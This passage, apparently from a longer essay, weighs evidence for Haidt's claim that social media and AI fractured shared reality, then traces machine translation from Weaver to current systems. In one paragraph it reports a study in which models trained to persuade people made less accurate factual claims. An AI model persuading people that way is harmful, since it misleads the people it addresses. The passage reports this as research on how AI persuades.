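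Experiments can separate the two explanations. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users saw. Four papers each report one of these experiments: *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023); *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (Guess and colleagues, 2023); *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023); and *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2024).

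Two teams have since run experiments on X, formerly Twitter. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* in 2025, and Germain Gauthier and colleagues published *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* in 2026.

| Experiment | What users got | How long | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
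| Guess and colleagues, feed order | Facebook or Instagram posts in order of time | 3 months | No significant change in polarization |
| Guess and colleagues, reshares | Facebook without reshared posts | 3 months | No significant change in polarization, but less knowledge of the news |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less Facebook content from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change in eight attitudes, among 23,377 users |
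| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook, or no Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero for polarization |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile partisan posts on X | 10 days | A shift of about 2 points out of 100 in feelings towards the other party, among 1,256 users |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | More conservative opinions after switching it on, but no significant change in hostility between parties |

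The experiment on reshares comes closest to testing Haidt's mechanism, since it removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Removing them had no detectable effect on how polarized people were.

Haidt could reasonably reply that the experiment gave some users a calmer feed but left everyone else able to share posts as before. A professor in the study could still have lost her job to a mob, so she would have had the same reasons to keep quiet. Three months is also a short time to undo ten years of change. Facebook's ordinary feed was also unusually tame that autumn. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that the company had introduced emergency changes during the study that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news.

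If the harm falls on whole societies, though, the evidence has to come from comparing societies, and that evidence is mixed. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021), followed the spread of fast mobile internet through 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. People's approval of their government fell where the internet arrived uncensored. This is some of the best support for Haidt's claim about institutions, but approval fell partly because people had found out about real corruption, and so saw their government more accurately than before.

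The timing fits Haidt's account less well. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, measured how much voters in twelve rich democracies disliked opposing parties over four decades. This dislike grew fastest in the United States. It fell in several of the other countries, including Germany and Sweden, although people there had the same like and share buttons. Haidt could plausibly argue that America's two-party system and cable news made it more vulnerable, but then the fragmentation he describes was already severe long before 2009.

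The experiments on X support his argument more strongly. Piccardi's team built a browser extension that used a large language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. The researchers estimate that feelings between the parties normally take about three years to change by the two points they measured. Nobody knows how long the effect would last. In the experiment by Gauthier's team, people who got the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and users who had followed such accounts kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. So the studies of 2020 may have found so little partly because they removed an influence after it had already affected users.

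All this makes a modest version of Haidt's claim likely. Platforms that promote hostile posts probably make people somewhat more hostile, and mobile internet seems to have somewhat reduced trust in governments. It is much less clear that these effects were large enough to destroy a whole country's shared reality in four years. Redesigning the platforms might not restore it. The communication scholar Sandra González-Bailón argues in *The Hardest Part Is Always People* (2026) that human behaviour shapes where a technology leads, and that design alone cannot guarantee it will serve collective goals.

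### What AI might add

Haidt already warned about AI in his 2022 essay. In 2018, when Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon talked of beating the media by flooding it with rubbish, people still had to write nearly all of it by hand. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, could write as many fluent essays as anyone wanted, on any topic and in any tone. Haidt expected a far more capable GPT-4 within a year or two, and OpenAI released it eleven months after his essay.

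In May 2023 he returned to the subject in The Atlantic with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, his own summary of their essay, he lists four threats:

- AI will pour far more garbage into public conversation.
- Personalized "super-influencers" will help companies, criminals and foreign agents to manipulate people.
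- Social media will become more addictive for children.
- AI will change social media in ways that strengthen authoritarian governments, particularly China's, and weaken democracies, particularly divided ones.

They proposed that platforms authenticate all users, including bots, label AI-generated images and audio, open their data to researchers, accept some legal liability for what they promote, and keep out children under 16.

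The first threat rests on the assumption that a shortage of falsehoods was limiting disinformation. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier dispute this in *Misinformation reloaded? Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* (2023). They argue that anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read, so extra supply should change little unless more people want them. After the 2024 elections, Meta reported that AI-made content was less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated on politics and social topics. This supports the sceptics, but the figure is Meta's own and excludes anything its fact-checkers missed, and AI video has become much more convincing since.

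Haidt became more alarmed. After *The Anxious Generation*, his book about smartphones and childhood, came out in 2024, he gave Noema an interview called *Social Media Messed Up Our Kids. Now It Is Making Us Ungovernable*. In a passage that Claremont McKenna College quotes, he predicts that AI will magnify the loss of authority "tenfold or even a hundredfold", because anyone will be able to make a video of anyone saying anything. This is a better argument than the one about supply, because fake videos can do harm even if nobody believes them. People who know how easy fakes are to make have an excuse to dismiss a real video.

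More recently he has spoken as though shared reality were already gone, and he has blamed social media more than AI. He told the World Economic Forum that social media had "ripped to shreds any shared sense of coherence, meaning, facts, truth". On AI, he talked mostly about jobs, friendship and children growing up with chatbots as their best friends. At MIT in March 2026 he still used Babel as his metaphor, and according to MIT's *Personal tech, social media, and the “decline of humanity”* (2026) he said technology had made it very hard "to ever have common facts, common truths, common stories again". When he discussed AI there, according to the student newspaper The Tech, he talked about the "irresponsible power" it gives people and gave sexual chatbots and AI-generated child pornography as examples. By October, in Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026), he was calling AI the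 largest disrupter of childhood yet.

Haidt has not published *Life After Babel*, the book meant to set out his whole argument about democracy. In 2023 he planned to write it and *The Anxious Generation* within three years. His newsletter's description still presents it as the second of the two but gives no publication date, and the list of books on his website leaves it out.

Experiments with chatbots have complicated his forecast. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted for at least two months. People who talked to the chatbot about something unrelated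 changed much less. The AI moved people back towards facts that others accept, and it worked because it could answer each person individually, which is the ability Haidt and Schmidt feared in super-influencers.

However, the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories, and chatbots given other instructions produce different results. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The models persuaded people largely by filling their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

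In both studies the researchers chose the chatbot and its instructions, but outside the laboratory people choose for themselves. If conservatives and progressives each pick a chatbot that agrees with them, the fragmentation Haidt describes will continue. If most people rely on the same two or three models, they may well agree on more facts than they did in 2022. A handful of companies would then have great influence over what those facts were, and Moore's complaint about the wrong kind of unity would apply to AI much better than it did to Haidt.

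## Machine translation as the repair of Babel

Haidt's essay uses the confusion of tongues as a metaphor, since the Americans it describes mostly speak English to one another. Researchers in machine translation, which uses computers to translate text or speech from one human language to another, apply the story to actual language barriers. They see these barriers as damage that engineers can at least partly undo.

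### Weaver's towers

The field of machine translation began with Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Translation* (1949), a memorandum he sent to about 200 acquaintances, he took it as obvious that having many languages is "a serious deterrent to international understanding" and hoped computers could help.

Weaver got the idea from wartime codebreaking. A mathematician had told him about a colleague who deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver concluded that all languages must share some statistical features, and he was tempted to treat a Chinese book as an English book written in the "Chinese code". He also suggested that a computer could work out whether "fast" means rapid or motionless from the words on either side. Large language models also rely on context, but they can use thousands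 of words, whereas Weaver was considering five.

Weaver's memorandum compares languages to towers, though it doesn't mention Babel. He imagined people living in tall closed towers, shouting to each other and barely hearing the replies. If they went downstairs, they could talk easily in a great basement shared by all the towers. The basement stood for "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language". A translator would go down into it from one language and come up in another, so people could keep their separate languages.

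Six years later, Weaver made the comparison with Babel himself in the foreword to a collection of essays. The translation scholar Lynne Bowker, writing in *Circuit* (2012), gives the foreword's title as "The New Tower". According to Slater's *Crypto-Monolingualism*, Weaver wrote that linguists, logicians and engineers were building "a new Tower of Anti-Babel" that would take people part of the way back to a "mythical situation of simplicity and power" in which they could communicate freely.

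By using the word "power", Weaver accepts the power reading's account of what the builders had. He wants people to have that power again, this time for good ends.

Slater thinks the foreword reveals a deeper hostility to linguistic variety, and argues that early machine translation researchers treated idiom, ambiguity and figures of speech as noise that hid a simple message. The US government spent $20 million on machine translation projects between 1956 and 1965. Victor Yngve, one of the researchers, complained that the world "pays a high price for the luxury of many separate languages".

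That is fair to Yngve but less fair to Weaver, who seems to have disliked the barrier between languages much more than the languages themselves. Mitchell, in *Unweaving Weaver from Contemporary Critiques of Machine Translation*, points out that Weaver owned 160 copies of *Alice in Wonderland* in 42 languages and wrote a book about how translators had coped with its puns. Weaver thought "perfect" translation almost certainly unattainable and wanted machines mainly for technical documents.

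### The Babel fish and Google Translate

Weaver assumed that people who understood each other would get on better. Douglas Adams made fun of that assumption in his 1979 comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which anyone who puts a small fish in one ear instantly understands every language. According to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Political Science Fiction* (2005), the fish has therefore caused "more and bloodier wars than anything else in the history of creation".

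The rabbis' story of the axe and the shovel has the opposite moral, since a builder dies because he misunderstands what another man asked for. Both morals can be true, because translation prevents quarrels that start from a mistake but also lets people discover that they want incompatible things. Translation doesn't guarantee peace, since even a shared language didn't prevent the American Civil War, in which most soldiers on both sides spoke English.

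Haidt took the hopeful view of translation, at least when describing the mood of 2011. Nearly every smartphone could run Google Translate by then. He suggested that humanity had "rebuilt the Tower of Babel" that year, and said people had "effectively overcome the curse of division by language". Unusually, he treats the rebuilt tower as a good thing, while critics of AGI think rebuilding it is wrong.

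### How much of the barrier is left

Even in 2026, Haidt's claim is close to true for the share of people covered but far too strong for the share of languages. Yao (2026) writes in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that the service covers almost 250 languages, less than 4 percent of the roughly 7,000 in use. Google says those languages serve 95 percent of the world's population, which is possible because a few languages have most of the speakers. About half of humanity has one of 20 languages as a mother tongue.

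Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes the first translation system to support more than 1,600 languages, though the team usually counts a language written in two scripts twice. Translation quality varies widely across these languages. By the team's measure, the system roughly doubles the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well, from about 200 to more than 400. For the rest, the team claims only "non-trivial performance".

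Translation quality depends heavily on how much translated text a system has to learn from. Alastruey and colleagues found one clear change in quality at about 40,000 sentence pairs and another at about a million. Above 50 million pairs, most systems do well. A language with hardly any translated text can still be translated well if it closely resembles a language with a lot of it.

Forty thousand pairs is roughly a Bible plus one other source, and the Bible is the main translated text in many small languages. The team trained its system partly on the Bible and tested it on the Gospel of John, in a benchmark covering 1,560 languages. The team admits that biblical language is often old and formal, and that a system that learns to write it will sound very unnatural. A good score on John is therefore weak evidence that the system could translate a lease or a text message.

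Systems also translate from small languages better than they translate into them. Older models could often interpret a sentence in such a language but couldn't produce anything close to it when translating from English. Meta's system can translate from all 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200 of them. Outsiders may therefore be able to understand speakers of a small language who still can't read what outsiders write. Those speakers then have as much reason as before to learn a bigger language.

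Nobody can measure these failures very reliably. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared people's and language models' judgements of translation quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, and agreement fell well below that. It was particularly low for languages with little text. For some languages the models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but that mainly shows how much the people disagreed.

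Speech translation has improved quickly for a much shorter list of languages. In June 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which turns speech in one language into speech in another almost in real time. PPC Land (2026) reported that it handles more than 70 languages, and that most earlier systems had to wait for the speaker to stop. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, it also copes with noisy places and needs no manual settings when people mix languages. A traveller can already hear Google's live translations through ordinary headphones, which is close to having Adams's fish for about one in a hundred languages. Yao reports that more than a third of live sessions last over five minutes.

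### Three things "one language" can mean

Suppose engineers finished the job and every language had a perfect translator. Whether that would reverse Babel depends on what people lost there, and "one language" can mean three things:

- Everyone speaks the same language.
- Everyone keeps their own language and understands everyone else.
- Everyone believes the same things.

Translation offers only mutual understanding between people who keep their own languages, as at Pentecost, and its recent advocates mostly say so. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022), in a section called "Reverting the Babel Curse", proposes keeping linguistic diversity "for its benefits" while sparing people years of study. Seargeant (2023), in *Tower of Babel*, describes computer translation as an alternative to a universal language. Tran (2026), in *Trans-Babelism Theory*, casts English as the modern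 Tower of Babel, a symbol of both unity and inequality, and thinks AI translation could make a world without a dominant common language possible.

Even perfect translation would not make people believe the same things. A woman might tell her American son-in-law, in Spanish, *El Congreso debe castigar a quienes robaron la elección*, and his phone would correctly translate it as "Congress must punish those who stole the election." But the sentence assumes that somebody stole the election, and he thinks nobody did.

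A better translator could not resolve their disagreement. He might have found the sentence easier to accept if the phone had translated it as "those who *allegedly* stole the election", but she didn't say "allegedly", and a faithful translation has to keep her assumption. The translation does let him see what they disagree about and ask her why she believes it. To settle the question, they would need a vote count, a court or a newspaper that they both trust, which is what Haidt means by shared reality. The phone could add a note on what election observers had found, but it would then be acting as a fact-checker, and she might reasonably ask who had chosen the facts.

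The same distinction explains why Haidt can date both the rebuilding of the tower and the start of its fall to 2011, which otherwise seems odd. Phones were making foreigners easier to understand while, on his account, Americans who shared a language were losing their shared beliefs. Google Translate had no bearing on that loss. Haidt's only mistake is to say that translation and connection had brought humanity closer than ever to being "one people", because strangers can understand each other's sentences without becoming a people.

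How welcome the repair is also depends on how Genesis 11 is read. On the overreach reading, a translator helps people escape a punishment. On the power reading, it removes a safety limit, so a better translator is more worrying. On the uniformity and origins readings, the variety of peoples is good, and there is much less reason for concern because a translator can leave that variety in place. The remaining question is whether AI translators actually do.

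### Does AI make everyone sound the same?

In *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language*, Michael Rosen (2026), who has written about AI and ancient Jewish sources, replies to Leo's warning about a single digital language. He calls large language models "the anti-Babel", nearly Weaver's phrase, because they work in many languages and help people communicate across them. In his view they don't "flatten or steamroll language" and even "render uniformity obsolete". But he also admits that some versions of ChatGPT and Claude tend to use similar vocabulary and sentence structures, and that modern technology threatens certain endangered languages, both of which support his opponents' case.

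The literary scholar Rita Raley raised a similar worry about machine translation in 2003. She argued that it rewards plain, easily translated writing and belongs to the same trend as the spread of global English. Mitchell answers that Raley blames machine translation for the habits of the whole computer industry and overlooks the practical help that even imperfect translation gives people who use other languages.

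Translating between two other languages through English can lose information. Alastruey and colleagues point out that the English "you" doesn't show the listener's gender or whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, and that English has few markers of formality. A Spanish speaker who asks a friend *¿Vienes?* has chosen the informal singular. Once the question becomes "Are you coming?", whoever translates the English into French has to guess between *tu* and *vous*, even though Spanish and French both make the distinction.

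Engineers can fix machine translation's reliance on English, and to some extent they have. According to MultiLingual's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Live Translate With Real-Time Speech-to-Speech Capabilities*, live translation in Google Meet used to work only to and from English, while the new model offers more than 2,000 language combinations. Meta's team also has people translate between Spanish and K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, instead of requiring English.

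Endangered languages are harder to help. Meta's researchers trace much of their decline to young people leaving the countryside for cities, where they study and work in an official language and become less fluent in their grandparents' language. Translation software didn't cause this decline, but it could help the generations talk to each other, though only if it can translate into the endangered language as well as from it.

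Rosen's claim is weakest when the AI helps decide what people say. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write in English on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with or without AI autocomplete suggestions. The suggestions tended towards American favourites such as pizza and Christmas. The Indians accepted 25 percent of the suggestions and the Americans 19 percent, but the Americans' writing sped up more, partly because the Indians had to correct more of what they accepted. With the AI's help the two groups wrote more alike, mainly because the Indians moved towards American style.

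The experiment was small, used short tasks and tested one model that is now old. It also measured writing, not thought, so it can't show that anyone came to prefer Christmas to Diwali. But everyone in it wrote in English, so better translation would not have prevented the effect. Rosen's best examples, such as live translation and transcription, begin with something a person has already said. When people instead ask a chatbot to write a letter for them, it may well write much the same letter in fluent Bengali as in fluent Spanish. The Netziv's complaint about "the same words" would then still apply, even though the languages had survived.
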